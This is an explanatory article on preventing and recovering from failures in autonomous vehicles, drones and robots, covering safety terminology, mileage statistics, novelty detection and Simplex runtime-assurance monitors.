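# Preventing Failures and Recovering from Them: Safety Strategies for Autonomous Systems

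## What is the difference between preventing a failure and recovering from one?

Autonomous systems are machines and programs that carry out a task without a person directing each step. Examples include robotaxis, drones, inspection robots and software agents, which are programs that operate other software on a user's behalf. Many of these systems work in places that their designers cannot fully describe beforehand, so their safety has two aims, prevention and recovery. Prevention, the older aim, covers every measure that makes a failure less likely, from better sensors to limits on where a machine may travel. Recovery means detecting a failure or a hazard and bringing the system to an acceptable state before harm occurs or grows.

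Prevention and recovery both come from earlier engineering fields, including aviation and fault-tolerant computing, where engineers use different terms. The same safeguard can count as prevention in one field and recovery in another, so any comparison of the two strategies needs consistent definitions.

### From fault to harm

A hypothetical case illustrates most of these terms. Late on a winter afternoon, a small delivery robot has to cross a street. The sun is low in the direction cars approach from, so the image from the camera facing that way is mostly white. The software finds no car in the white area, registers the lane as empty and drives the robot off the kerb. The driver of an approaching car swerves to miss the robot and knocks down a cyclist.

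A *fault* is a defect or abnormal condition in a component, in software or in data that can lead to a failure. The fault here is the white picture. A *failure* is a departure from the behaviour that safety requires, and here it occurs when the robot enters the lane without a view of the traffic. A *hazard* is a state of the system and its surroundings from which harm can follow. In this case, the robot is in the lane, the car is close and the driver is short of room. The harm is the cyclist's injury. The same fault and failure would have hurt nobody on an empty street.

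No part is broken in this story, and the camera performs exactly as its maker promised, so a definition of safety that covers only malfunctions would miss the problem. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, trace how the standards for road vehicles came to include such cases. Under ISO 26262, the standard for functional safety, a hazard arises from malfunctioning behaviour, meaning a failure or a departure from the design intent. ISO 21448 adds hazards that come from incomplete requirements or from the technical limits of a working system. A specific circumstance that turns such a weakness into hazardous behaviour is called a "triggering condition", and low sun fits that description. A definition of failure that covers the robot must therefore include unsafe behaviour that occurs without a faulty component.

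*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a widely used 2004 glossary by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, places an *error* between the fault and the failure. An error is a part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure later. In the robot, it is the false entry "lane empty". Many errors never affect what the system does. If the robot turns the corner instead of crossing, or if a cloud covers the sun and the next picture overwrites the entry, the error has no effect. While the robot is running, the earliest a safeguard can catch the problem is after the error appears and before the robot starts to move.

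Preventing a failure means dealing with its cause before the robot leaves the kerb. The designers can fit a lens hood, choose a camera that tolerates glare, train the software on pictures with the sun in them, or keep robots away from that street in the hour before sunset. Recovery starts once something has gone wrong. For example, when the robot's radar detects a moving object where its camera detects nothing, the robot halts and reverses onto the pavement.

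Avižienis and colleagues use "recovery" more narrowly, for what happens after the system has detected an error. They distinguish rollback, returning to a state from before the error, from rollforward, moving to a new state without detected errors. Reversing to the kerb resembles rollback, and hurrying on to the far side resembles rollforward. The comparison is imperfect because a computer can restore its own memory, but a robot cannot put the car back where it was.

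### The bow-tie diagram

Safety engineers often draw prevention and recovery in one diagram shaped like a bow tie. The knot in the middle is the "top event", the moment when someone or something loses control. Possible causes fan out to the left and possible consequences to the right. In *How does bowtie work*, a short guide from the CAA, the United Kingdom's aviation regulator, the measures on the left eliminate a threat or stop it from causing the top event. The measures on the right make a bad consequence less likely or less severe.

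The top event is an unsafe state that has not yet become an accident. *Bow Tie Methodology*, a guide from DASA, Australia's military aviation safety authority, gives the example of an engine failure in flight, when there is still time for recovery controls to work. The guide uses "hazard" unusually, to mean the normal activity while it remains under control, so the table calls that element the activity.

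| Part of the diagram | The robot at the crossing |
|---|---|
| Activity under control | A delivery robot crosses a public street in traffic |
| Causes | Low sun whitens the camera picture; a parked van hides the lane |
| Preventative controls | Lens hood and glare-tolerant camera; no trips on that street near sunset; a route with open sight lines |
| Top event | The robot enters the lane without a view of the traffic |
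| Recovery controls | Radar detects the car and the robot reverses; lights and a horn warn the driver |
| Consequences | Injury to a cyclist due to a swerve; damage to a car due to a collision |

Such a diagram can make a system look better protected than it is, so DASA's guide sets conditions on what counts as a control. An effective control has to both detect the threat and act on it. A fire detector, for example, qualifies only if it sets off something like a suppression system. By that test, a warning light on an operator's screen counts as a barrier for the robot only if somebody or something then stops the wheels.

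Controls must also be independent of the problems they handle. A device powered by the engine cannot protect against engine failure, and a glare monitor cannot reliably infer the state of the road from the same image that the glare has turned white. If the designers use one radar both to decide whether to set off and to trigger the retreat, the diagram shows two barriers, but dirt on that radar disables both. Avižienis and colleagues call this general problem a lack of "failure independence coverage", meaning that the designers assumed parts would fail separately when in operation they fail together.

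### Stopping, carrying on, and carrying on with less

Recovery can leave a machine in different conditions. A *fail-safe* system stops its task and enters a defined safe state. A *fail-operational* system keeps working at full performance despite the fault. In *graceful degradation*, the system keeps working at a reduced level, perhaps more slowly or with fewer functions. For example, a car engine's limp-home mode lets the driver continue the trip at reduced speed.

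Actual usage is looser. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) reviewed the automotive literature and found that many publications use terms such as "fail-operational" without defining them, and that the existing definitions conflict. Some writers call a vehicle fail-operational if it continues its normal service after a failure, while others require only that it keep a core function working until it reaches a safe stop.

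Stolte and colleagues propose to sort the cases by four questions. Is there a fault? Can the system stay in a safe state, one without unreasonable risk? Does it still provide its function? How well does it perform? They write *f* for a particular combination of faults and *o(f)* for the system's operability:

- *o(f)* = 1 when the system is in a safe state and provides its function
- *o(f)* = 0 when it is in a safe state and does not provide its function
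- *o(f)* = −1 in every other case

A value of −1 means that the system is fail-unsafe for those faults, and 0 means that it is fail-safe. At a value of 1, the system is fail-operational if the performance still available is at least the nominal performance, which is the performance expected without faults. If the available performance is lower, the system is "fail-degraded", the paper's term for graceful degradation.

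Their worked example is a car that steers by electronics alone, with two motors pushing the same steering rack. When motor A develops a fault, a safety mechanism forces it to zero torque. Motor A is fail-safe because it stops in a controlled way, but the steering as a whole gets a different label, which depends on motor B. The steering may still be fail-operational if motor B can supply the entire range of torque the car requires. If motor B covers only part of that range, but enough for safe driving, the steering is fail-degraded.

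The robot with the white picture can go the same ways. If its radar and a second camera give it as good a view as before, it crosses as usual and is fail-operational. If they give a poorer view, it might cross only at traffic lights and at walking pace, which is graceful degradation. If it waits on the pavement until the sun has set, it is fail-safe. Stopping dead in the middle of the lane could well be fail-unsafe, because a safe state depends on the neighbours too. (In automated driving the stopped state that a vehicle aims for has the name "minimal risk condition", which is no guarantee of low risk.)

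These labels apply only to stated faults. A robot that copes with glare may not cope with glare and a muddy radar together, and one such uncovered combination refutes the claim that the robot as a whole is fail-safe. The scheme also does not fit glare exactly. Stolte and colleagues assume a sufficient specification, a full account of the technology's limits, and faults that can be distinguished and counted, though they concede that counting them may not be feasible in real, complex systems. Sunlight washes out an image gradually, so somebody has to choose the point at which the loss counts as a fault.

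### Where one places the failure

The steering motor example also shows why people disagree about whether a given safeguard prevents a failure or recovers from one. Avižienis and colleagues base their glossary on a chain in which a fault causes an error, an error can cause a failure, and a component's failure is a fault in the larger system that contains it. The same event therefore has a different label at each level. A company that makes aircraft engines tries to prevent engine failures. If an engine fails anyway, the crew has to recover from the failure, and for the passengers that recovery prevents a crash.

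An emergency stop can also be both prevention and recovery. Suppose that the radar detects the car while the robot is already in the lane, and the robot brakes and reverses. The robot has recovered from a failure of the perception software, which reported an empty lane, and prevented a collision. The computing term "fault tolerance" also covers both ideas. Avižienis and colleagues describe it as avoiding failures in the presence of faults, and say that this is done through detection and recovery.

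If the system detects the conflict between radar and camera two seconds earlier, while the robot is still on the pavement, it recovers from a failure of the perception software. The robot as a whole has done nothing unsafe, so its own failure has been prevented. A statement such as "this fleet relies on recovery" is therefore incomplete unless the speaker specifies which system's failure is meant. For questions of public safety, it is usually most useful to consider how the whole machine behaves around people, because that is where harm begins.

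Safeguards are better sorted by when they act than by when engineers build them. In *Grand Challenges in Resilience*, Bagchi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2019) distinguish resilience by design from resilience by reaction, the ability to "bounce back" at runtime after a disturbance. They add that the two are intertwined, since designers can build the reaction in. The robot's reversing routine, for example, was written months before the sun got into the lens, but it is still a recovery measure because it acts after the failure.

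### The open environment and its limits on paper

How much a designer can prevent depends on how much of the system's setting the designer can list in advance. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) uses London's Docklands Light Railway, which has run without drivers for decades, as its example of a well-defined and partly controlled setting. Physical controls keep people off the tracks, and a signalling system controls the trains' movements. Autonomous cars on public roads and robots that share a factory floor with workers have no such protection. Their surroundings are complex, and their sensors observe only part of them. They operate in *open environments*, which change during use and whose objects, events and rules nobody can fully list at design time. Testing cannot fully remove the limits on prevention in these environments.

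Engineers respond by defining an *operational design domain*, the set of conditions, such as place, weather and speed, in which they design a system to operate. Regulators have taken up the idea. A United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). An earlier draft required manufacturers to describe the domain's geographic limits, road types and conditions, speed limits, weather and lighting, and the other road users to expect, according to the law firm Sidley's briefing *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A comparable document for the delivery robot could exclude any crossing where the sun is within a few degrees of the camera's line of sight.

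Such a boundary is a preventive measure, and it works only if someone enforces it, as a pilot does by checking the forecast and declining to fly. With no pilot on board, Koopman and Widen argue, the duty falls by default on the autonomous system, which has to refuse a trip that would begin outside its domain. It must also respond acceptably when conditions push it out at short notice, as when heavy rain arrives on a day with a sunny forecast. McDermid and colleagues also call it unrealistic to assume that a system will always stay inside the intended conditions, and they make safety outside them a separate phase of the engineering work. The sun's position is predictable to the minute, but glare reflected off a wet road is harder to predict, so even a system with a carefully drawn domain needs a way to recover when conditions push it outside.

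### Safety-I and Safety-II

Another pair of terms comes from the study of people at work. *From Safety-I to Safety-II* (Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite, 2015) explains them for health care. *Safety-I* defines safety as a state in which as few things as possible go wrong. It usually involves finding the causes of accidents and risks, then eliminating those causes or putting barriers in their way. *Safety-II* defines safety as the ability to succeed under varying conditions, so that as many things as possible go right. On this view, things go right because people continually adjust their work to the conditions, and safety management should understand and support those adjustments.

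Safety-I includes both prevention and recovery, so the distinction between Safety-I and Safety-II is not the same as the one between preventing failures and recovering from them. Darby (2014), in *Work-As-Done*, quotes Hollnagel's 2014 definition in a book review. Under that definition, Safety-I works either by eliminating the causes of malfunctions and hazards or "by containing their effects", which covers both halves of the bow-tie. For example, a reversing routine that engineers specified in advance is a form of recovery that belongs to ordinary Safety-I.

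Safety-II also considers adjustments that nobody specified. A human courier at the same crossing shades her eyes, waits a moment longer than usual, listens for an engine and steps out behind another pedestrian. Nothing has failed, so there is no top event to put in a diagram. Her small adjustments achieve what the robot needs a lens hood, a radar and a rule about sunset to do. People disagree about how far this view should change safety practice.

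## Why can failures in an open environment not all be prevented?

Safety engineers prevent failures by following an established procedure that starts from a description of the system's surroundings. Dietterich (2025), in *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?*, illustrates it with a self-driving lorry on a freeway:

1. Define the operational design domain, in this case the freeway.
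2. List the scenarios the lorry may meet and the harm each could do. If a car cuts in from the left, for example, the lorry may hit it, be hit from behind or run off the road.
3. Set requirements, including a level of risk that society accepts. The lecture's figure is one death in 100 million hours.
4. Divide the design into subsystems, each with its own requirements, and add safeguards such as duplicate parts.
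5. Verify that the lorry meets the requirements, and validate that it does the job people need.
6. Certify the lorry, put it into service and keep monitoring it.

Engineers cannot list every scenario that could occur in an open environment, and the later steps cannot make up for the ones they miss. They verify the lorry against its requirements, and no requirement covers a scenario that nobody thought of. The lorry can therefore pass every test and still meet a situation it was never tested for, such as a mattress sliding across its lane in a crosswind.

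Machine learning widens the gap. Nobody writes down what counts as a pedestrian, so the training pictures serve as the specification, and developers have often gathered those pictures for other purposes. Learning theory offers statistical guarantees only for inputs drawn from the same distribution as the training data. Dietterich warns that if the lorry operates in conditions that the data barely cover, its errors can be arbitrarily large.

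Showing that a vehicle has a low risk of fatal crashes takes a very long driving record, so developers who cannot list every hazard cannot easily rely on driving experience instead.

### How many miles are enough?

Suppose that a vehicle has the same small probability *F* of being in a fatal crash in every mile. The chance of one mile without a death is 1 − *F*, and the chance of *n* such miles in a row is (1 − *F*)ⁿ. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, use this formula to find how long a clean record must be. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below *F*, a developer needs a record so long that a vehicle with rate *F* would achieve it only 5% of the time:

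(1 − *F*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *F*)

The numerator is almost exactly −3, and for small *F* the denominator is very close to −*F*, so the answer is about 3/*F*. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. For a rate of one death per 100 million miles, it gives 300 million miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock use the actual American rate for 2013, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and get 275 million. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years to drive that far.

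Those figures are a lower bound because they assume no deaths. With one death, the same kind of calculation gives about 4.7/*F*, or some 474 million miles. A developer whose vehicle has its first fatal crash at mile 300 million would have to drive about 175 million more to make the original claim. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) examines a company in this position that attributes the death to bad luck and asks to continue testing. The longer the company drove without a death, the more extra miles it needs to restore the same confidence. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating the death rate to within 20% of its true value would require about 8.8 billion miles.

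One objection is that this counting ignores what engineers know about a car before it reaches the road. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post on a system-safety mailing list, points out that nobody would develop a vehicle without abundant precautions, so the sensible question is how much the driving adds to the engineers' existing confidence. Bayesian statistics can answer this, but the answer depends on how much prior confidence the engineers can justify. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes a cautious Bayesian method that starts from a limited claim, such as "the failure rate is below *g* with probability *θ*". This method can reduce the required testing to a feasible amount if prior confidence is already high, but it can also increase the amount required. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) considers a claim that a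 vehicle's death rate is 20% below that of human drivers, with 43 deaths on record. The cautious method needs ten to twenty times as many miles as the classical one in this case, because it excludes optimistic assumptions that go unnoticed in the other methods.

### What an update does to the record

The formula also treats every mile as a trial of the same vehicle. Robotaxi companies change their software repeatedly, and *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* holds that test miles support a reliability claim only for the version that drove them. Reliability may improve over a series of releases, but a release can be worse than the one before it, so each version needs some road testing. Miles driven by earlier versions still have some value if engineers can show that a change did not affect the relevant behaviour, but they need an engineering argument to show this because the mileage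 is not evidence of it.

The largest published record comes from Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, in five American metropolitan areas. The company compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same places:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
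|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

The company calculated these figures itself, but it used crash reports that it must file with the federal government, and other researchers can repeat the calculations. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, also found fewer crashes (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). Its researchers read the incident narratives and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would report to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The results varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in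 San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. The institute could not calculate a rate for any other company, because only Waymo discloses its driverless mileage.

The evidence for preventing injuries is strong. The serious-injury figures amount to about 3 crashes where the benchmark predicts about 58, a gap very unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence on deaths is inconclusive. At the 2013 national rate, the rule of three requires 275 million miles without a death, slightly more than the 271.3 million Waymo has driven. Waymo's record also includes a death. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, an Arizona news report, describes a motorcyclist who ran into the back of a Waymo car in September 2025, fell into the road and died after another car struck him. The Waymo car may not have been at fault, but the human benchmarks also count crashes regardless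 of fault. Waymo concludes that it has too few miles to test deaths separately.

The 271 million miles also combine many software releases. Waymo argues that splitting the record by release would weaken the statistics, and it approves each release through a separate process. Waymo (2026) reported a little over 220 million miles through the end of March, so the fleet now drives about 50 million miles a quarter. At that pace, a single release would have to run unchanged on every car for about a year and a half to reach 300 million miles without a death.

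An average can also hide particular hazards. In Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), Koopman objects that such dashboards can serve as publicity that plays down rare real-world cases, embarrassing traffic jams and minor incidents. The comparison covers only surface streets in cities with little or no snow, so a company that expands to freeways or a snowy city starts with much less evidence.

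### Hazards missing from the list

A car can have a low crash rate and still face thousands of situations that its makers never considered. Koopman and Widen argue that the usual definitions of safety assume a known environment and so account too little for such situations.

ISO 26262 is based on the premise that a system is safe if it perfectly carries out its design intent, including the measures against identified hazards. ISO 21448 also covers hazardous scenarios that nobody has identified yet. Under this standard, developers use analysis and trials to reduce the number of such scenarios until the remaining risk is reasonable. Koopman and Widen dispute the standard's assumption that developers can get this far before they release the vehicle. UL 4600, an American standard written for autonomous vehicles, requires a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system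 is safe. By definition, a safety case applies to a given application in a given environment, so it no longer shows that the system is safe if the environment turns out to be different.

Whether developers can finish the list before release depends on how the hazards are distributed. Koopman and Widen describe a *heavy-tailed* distribution, in which a great many hazards each occur very rarely. Suppose, for example, that there are 10,000 different hazards and a car meets each one once in 100 million miles on average. The car then meets a hazard about every 10,000 miles. After 50 million miles of testing, the developers have met about 3,900 of the hazards. Even if they fix every one perfectly, about 6,100 remain, and the car still meets an unfamiliar hazard about every 16,500 miles. If the risk had come from ten common hazards instead, the same testing would have found them all.

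Robotaxis in the United States have encountered hazards that seem to belong to such a tail. Koopman and Widen's examples include cars that dragged downed power lines and emergency tape along a street, and a car that drove through a construction zone into wet concrete. Another robotaxi, following an articulated bus, tracked only the front half and crashed into the back half. Engineers can easily add any of these hazards to a list afterwards. Sometimes a company withdraws from a setting instead. In May 2026, Waymo paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to improve how its cars handle construction sites.

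Koopman and Widen propose definitions that no longer depend on a fully described environment:

| Term | Existing definition | Proposed definition |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | No unreasonable risk (ISO 26262) | The system meets every safety constraint, as a safety case shows |
| Risk | Probability and severity of harm (ISO 26262) | Probability of a loss, or of a pattern of losses, and its importance to the people affected |
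| Harm or loss | Physical injury to people (ISO 26262) | Any adverse outcome, including damage to property or the environment and costs imposed on society |
| Safety case | Covers a given application in a given environment (UL 4600) | Covers a comprehensive set of constraints, with no limit to a stated environment |

A *safety constraint* is a limit that some affected group places on the system. Low overall risk is one such limit, and others might forbid a car from blocking a fire engine or shifting deaths from passengers to pedestrians. The proposal also extends safety engineering over the vehicle's whole life, so a manufacturer has to keep looking for hazards after release. UL 4600 already covers part of this by requiring manufacturers to track safety indicators in service and use what they learn.

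New definitions would stop a manufacturer from avoiding responsibility for an unlisted hazard by answering that the situation lay outside the stated environment. They would not make the hazard any easier to foresee. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) reach a similar position in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*. They want the assurance argument for a vehicle to cover whether it will stay trustworthy as its surroundings change. They also want people to have grounds, before the vehicle goes into service, for confidence in how it will adapt.

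Formal proof offers limited help here. Engineers can sometimes prove *pointwise robustness*, meaning that small changes to a particular input don't change a network's output. Bloomfield and colleagues reject such proofs as evidence that the whole system is robust. For example, proving that a network's output stays the same when a picture of a cyclist is slightly altered doesn't establish how the network will respond to a kind of vehicle that appears in none of the pictures.

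### Why detectors miss what is new

If designers cannot list every hazard, they can try to make the machine detect unfamiliar inputs. A runtime monitor, which checks for unsafe conditions during operation, can then start a fallback. The usual methods compare a new input with the training data. A distance-based detector measures the input's distance from the nearest training example. A density-based detector fits a probability distribution *P* to the training data and calculates −log *P*(*x*) for a new input *x*. This value is large when inputs like *x* are rare. Either method raises an alarm when its result exceeds a threshold.

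Distances between raw pixels are of little use, because two photographs of the same dog can differ in almost every pixel. Detectors instead measure distances between features a neural network has learned. But the network learns only the features it needs for its task, so one trained to tell cats from lorries may not learn what distinguishes either from a hovercraft.

Dietterich and Guyer tested the consequences in 2022. They used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and treated six of its ten classes as known and four as novel. Their network represented each photograph as a point in a 384-dimensional space. Training had pulled the known classes away from the centre into separate clusters. Most of the novel photographs stayed near the centre, and the rest landed inside the clusters of known classes.

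Both outcomes are difficult for a detector because the strange objects lay in the middle or among the familiar ones, not far away from everything familiar. A detector can learn to flag objects near the centre, where the features of every known class are weak. But it cannot tell a novel photograph inside a known cluster from the familiar ones, because no threshold on distance separates two points that lie together. On a road, a car might classify an unfamiliar vehicle as a bicycle and predict that it will move like one, with no sign that anything is wrong.

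Koopman and Widen give a similar example. If the training data contain too few people in yellow clothing, training does not require the network to learn that the colour matters to safety. The software may then fail to recognise a construction worker in yellow who is directing traffic, or fail to recognise a person at all.

Detection has improved since that experiment, and in his 2025 lecture Dietterich credits deep learning and large vision models with major gains. Developers train these models on all the data they can find, and add rotated pictures, simulated snow and synthetic scenes, so that the network learns enough features to represent objects it has never seen. A Onewheel, a board that its rider balances on a single wheel, would still be new to such a network, but its representation would be more likely to differ from those of bicycles and pedestrians. Dietterich calls the methods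 mature but says that none can guarantee to detect all novelty. A detector can catch many unfamiliar objects, but a manufacturer cannot assume that a scene is familiar because the detector has flagged nothing.

### Robust yet fragile

Careful prevention can leave a system more exposed to surprises. Dietterich describes engineered systems as "robust yet fragile", meaning robust to known hazards but vulnerable to new ones, and connects this with Carlson and Doyle's theory of highly optimised tolerance. Because money and weight are usually limited, engineers protect against known hazards and economise elsewhere, which leaves the finished design with little margin before it fails.

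Suppose the delivery robot from the first section has a route that runs entirely along one-way streets. Its designers fit an excellent glare-resistant camera facing the oncoming traffic and leave out the camera on the other side to save weight. For years the robot is safer on this route than a model with two ordinary cameras. Then roadworks reverse the traffic, and the robot can no longer see the oncoming cars, which the two-camera model would still detect.

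Optimising is still worthwhile, since the better camera may have prevented many accidents in the meantime. But some spare capacity with no assigned hazard, such as the second camera or a lower speed, gives a machine a better chance when the list of hazards proves incomplete. It is tempting to cut that capacity because it has drawbacks every day and helps only occasionally.

### How far a search for failures can go

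Developers can search for hazards in simulation instead of waiting for them to appear on the road, and train the system on what they find. AdvSim, a method that Wang and colleagues published for self-driving vehicles, starts from a recording of an expert's drive that includes the map, the paths of all road users and readings from the lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. The software alters the acceleration and steering of one or more other vehicles, simulates what the lidar would have detected, runs the complete driving system and scores the result for collisions, broken traffic laws and discomfort. After many attempts, it keeps the alteration with the worst score.

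Dietterich reports that these altered scenes raised collisions by 376%, to almost five times the original number. When the developers retrained the system on the original data together with the adversarial scenes, collisions fell to 17.7% of cases. These scenes are much more dangerous than ordinary traffic, where such a rate would be alarming, and the developers had retrained the system only once. It is not known whether further rounds would bring the rate close to zero.

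A related technique estimates how often failures would occur in practice. It fits a model *P* of normal operation, then simulates from a different distribution *Q* that makes failures common. It weights each failure *s* by *P*(*s*)/*Q*(*s*), so a failure that appears a hundred times too often in simulation counts for one hundredth as much. Moss and colleagues applied such a method to software that finds runways in images. In their simulations, 57.2% of cases were failures, compared with 0.6% under ordinary random sampling, and they estimated a failure probability of about 5.8 in a thousand. Finding failures nearly a hundred times as often makes it practical to study events too rare for road testing.

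Past accidents are another source of scenarios. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every simulated crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver.

All these methods can search only the space of situations that somebody has described. AdvSim changes how vehicles move, so it can find a dangerous way of cutting in, but not that wet concrete looks like road. The estimate for the runway software depends on *P*, the designers' model of normal conditions, and a condition missing from that model adds nothing to the calculated risk. Better simulators enlarge the space, and developers can add each new surprise from the road. But each round of retraining also creates a new version of the software, and the miles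 driven by earlier versions only partly apply to it.

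## How does a machine notice a failure in time and switch to a safe behaviour?

Automatic recovery is a loop of five steps. The machine detects that something is wrong, diagnoses the cause, decides on a response, switches to it and later returns to normal operation. Suppose a propeller on an inspection drone cracks in flight. The drone detects the problem when it tilts further than commanded. Its software compares the motors and finds the one producing too little lift. The drone decides to land on the nearest flat roof, switches from the inspection program to a landing program, and stays on the roof until a technician replaces the propeller.

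Alexis (2020), in *Towards a Science of Resilient Robotic Autonomy*, points out that a robot can respond to an internal fault only if it observes the relevant states and estimates what has failed and how badly. A machine can respond sooner when the same fallback suits many causes. For example, a car that brakes for any object in its lane can start to slow down before it has identified the object.

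Alves, Bhatt and colleagues (2018) explain in *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems* that the safety of conventional aircraft electronics relies on an automated function handing control to a pilot when there is a problem. A machine with nobody on board often has to handle the problem itself, and it has to finish while a safe outcome is still possible.

### The Simplex architecture

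Engineers use the term *runtime assurance* for mechanisms that check a controller's commands during operation and replace or modify the unsafe ones. A widely studied version is the *Simplex architecture*, which *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates to about twenty years earlier. It has three parts:

- The *complex controller* does the job well, but engineers cannot fully verify it. It may be a neural network.
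- The *safety controller* performs less well, but it is simple enough for engineers to verify. In a car, it might only brake and hold the lane.
- The *decision module*, a runtime monitor, chooses which controller's commands reach the motors.

The names vary. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), for example, calls the two controllers "high-performance" and "high-assurance".

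The parts repeat the same cycle many times a second:

1. The sensors send their readings to both controllers, and each computes a command.
2. The monitor predicts the state that the complex controller's command would lead to.
3. If the safety controller could still keep the system safe from that state, the monitor passes the complex controller's command to the motors.
4. Otherwise, the monitor passes on the safety controller's command instead.
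5. While the safety controller is in charge, the monitor also checks whether it can return control.

*A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018) applies the design to drones and describes its core idea as tolerating faults instead of trying to avoid them all. The monitor only checks where the complex controller's command would take the drone, so it does not need to identify whether the controller contains a programming error or is under attack.

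According to Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, engineers do not have to verify the safety mechanism again when they change the main controller, because the mechanism does not depend on how that controller works. This is useful for software that changes often. A robotaxi's mileage record, by contrast, loses some of its value as evidence of safety with every software release. Hobbs and colleagues still expect engineers to have some confidence in the main controller, and present runtime assurance as an addition to it.

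*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the guarantee also requires the safety controller and the decision module to run correctly in every control cycle. If they share a processor with the complex controller, a program that freezes the processor can disable all three.

A system that has switched to a fallback also needs a rule for returning to normal operation. An *unlatched* system gives control back as soon as the alarm condition ends. This can cause *chatter*, or rapid switching back and forth. For example, a car at the edge of its safe region may brake, speed up and brake again within seconds, which wears out its parts and frightens its passengers. One remedy is to make the condition for returning stricter than the condition for switching. A *latched* system stays in the fallback until it meets a separate release condition, such as a fixed time, a particular position or approval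 from a human operator. Some newer filters avoid the abrupt switch by changing the original command only as much as safety requires, but they need more computation.

### Recoverable states

The monitor must be able to identify the states from which the safety controller can keep the system safe. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state *admissible* if it satisfies all the safety constraints at that moment. The *recoverable states* are a smaller set, *R*. If the safety controller takes over in any state in *R*, every later state is also in *R*.

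Hobbs and colleagues illustrate the difference with a car two feet from a wall and moving towards it at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything, so its state is admissible, but no action can prevent the crash. A monitor that responded only to violated constraints would not raise an alarm until the car hit the wall.

For a car that drives straight at a wall, the set has a simple formula. Let *d* be the distance to the wall, *v* the speed and *a* the strongest braking available. The car needs a distance of *v*²/(2*a*) to stop, so a state is recoverable when

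*d* ≥ *v*²/(2*a*)

If the brakes take effect only after a delay *τ*, the car covers a further distance *vτ* at full speed, and the condition becomes

*d* ≥ *vτ* + *v*²/(2*a*)

Real vehicles have many more variables, and a formula may not be available. Engineers can calculate a safe region in advance, but Hobbs and colleagues warn that the methods scale badly to complex systems and may greatly underestimate the region. An underestimate makes the monitor intervene when it does not need to. Alternatively, the computer can simulate, in each cycle of operation, what would happen if the fallback started now. It checks that the simulated path stays admissible and ends in a state already known to be safe, such as a standstill for a car or a holding circle for an aeroplane. This method handles changing surroundings better, but the prediction becomes less reliable as the simulated path gets longer.

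*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) uses a related method for autonomous vehicles, in which the computer calculates the set of states a vehicle could reach over a short period. Calculations made during operation may not finish in time. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes designs that check a series of commands while the system runs and use a stored safe plan if the check takes too long. With any of these methods, the monitor's reliability depends on how accurately it describes the recoverable region.

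### How delay removes the option of stopping

A car travelling at 15 metres per second (54 kilometres per hour) and braking at 6 m/s² needs 15²/(2 × 6) = 18.75 metres to stop once the brakes act. A delay of half a second before the brakes act adds 7.5 metres, for a total of about 26 metres. A full second adds 15 metres, bringing the total to about 34 metres.

| Speed | Braking | Delay | Distance during delay | Braking distance | Total |
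|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s | 6 m/s² | 0.5 s | 7.5 m | 18.8 m | 26.3 m |
| 15 m/s | 6 m/s² | 1.0 s | 15.0 m | 18.8 m | 33.8 m |
| 15 m/s | 3 m/s² (slippery road) | 0.5 s | 7.5 m | 37.5 m | 45.0 m |
| 10 m/s | 6 m/s² | 1.0 s | 10.0 m | 8.3 m | 18.3 m |

Suppose a pedestrian steps into the lane 30 metres ahead. With a delay of half a second, the car stops almost 4 metres short. With a delay of one second, it has only 15 metres left when the brakes engage, and it hits the pedestrian at about 6.7 m/s (24 km/h). The brakes and the fallback are the same in both cases, so the slower detector alone made the state unrecoverable.

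The delay includes the time to capture an image, process it, choose a response and build up pressure in the brakes. For a pedestrian at 30 metres, the total delay must not exceed (30 − 18.75)/15 = 0.75 seconds.

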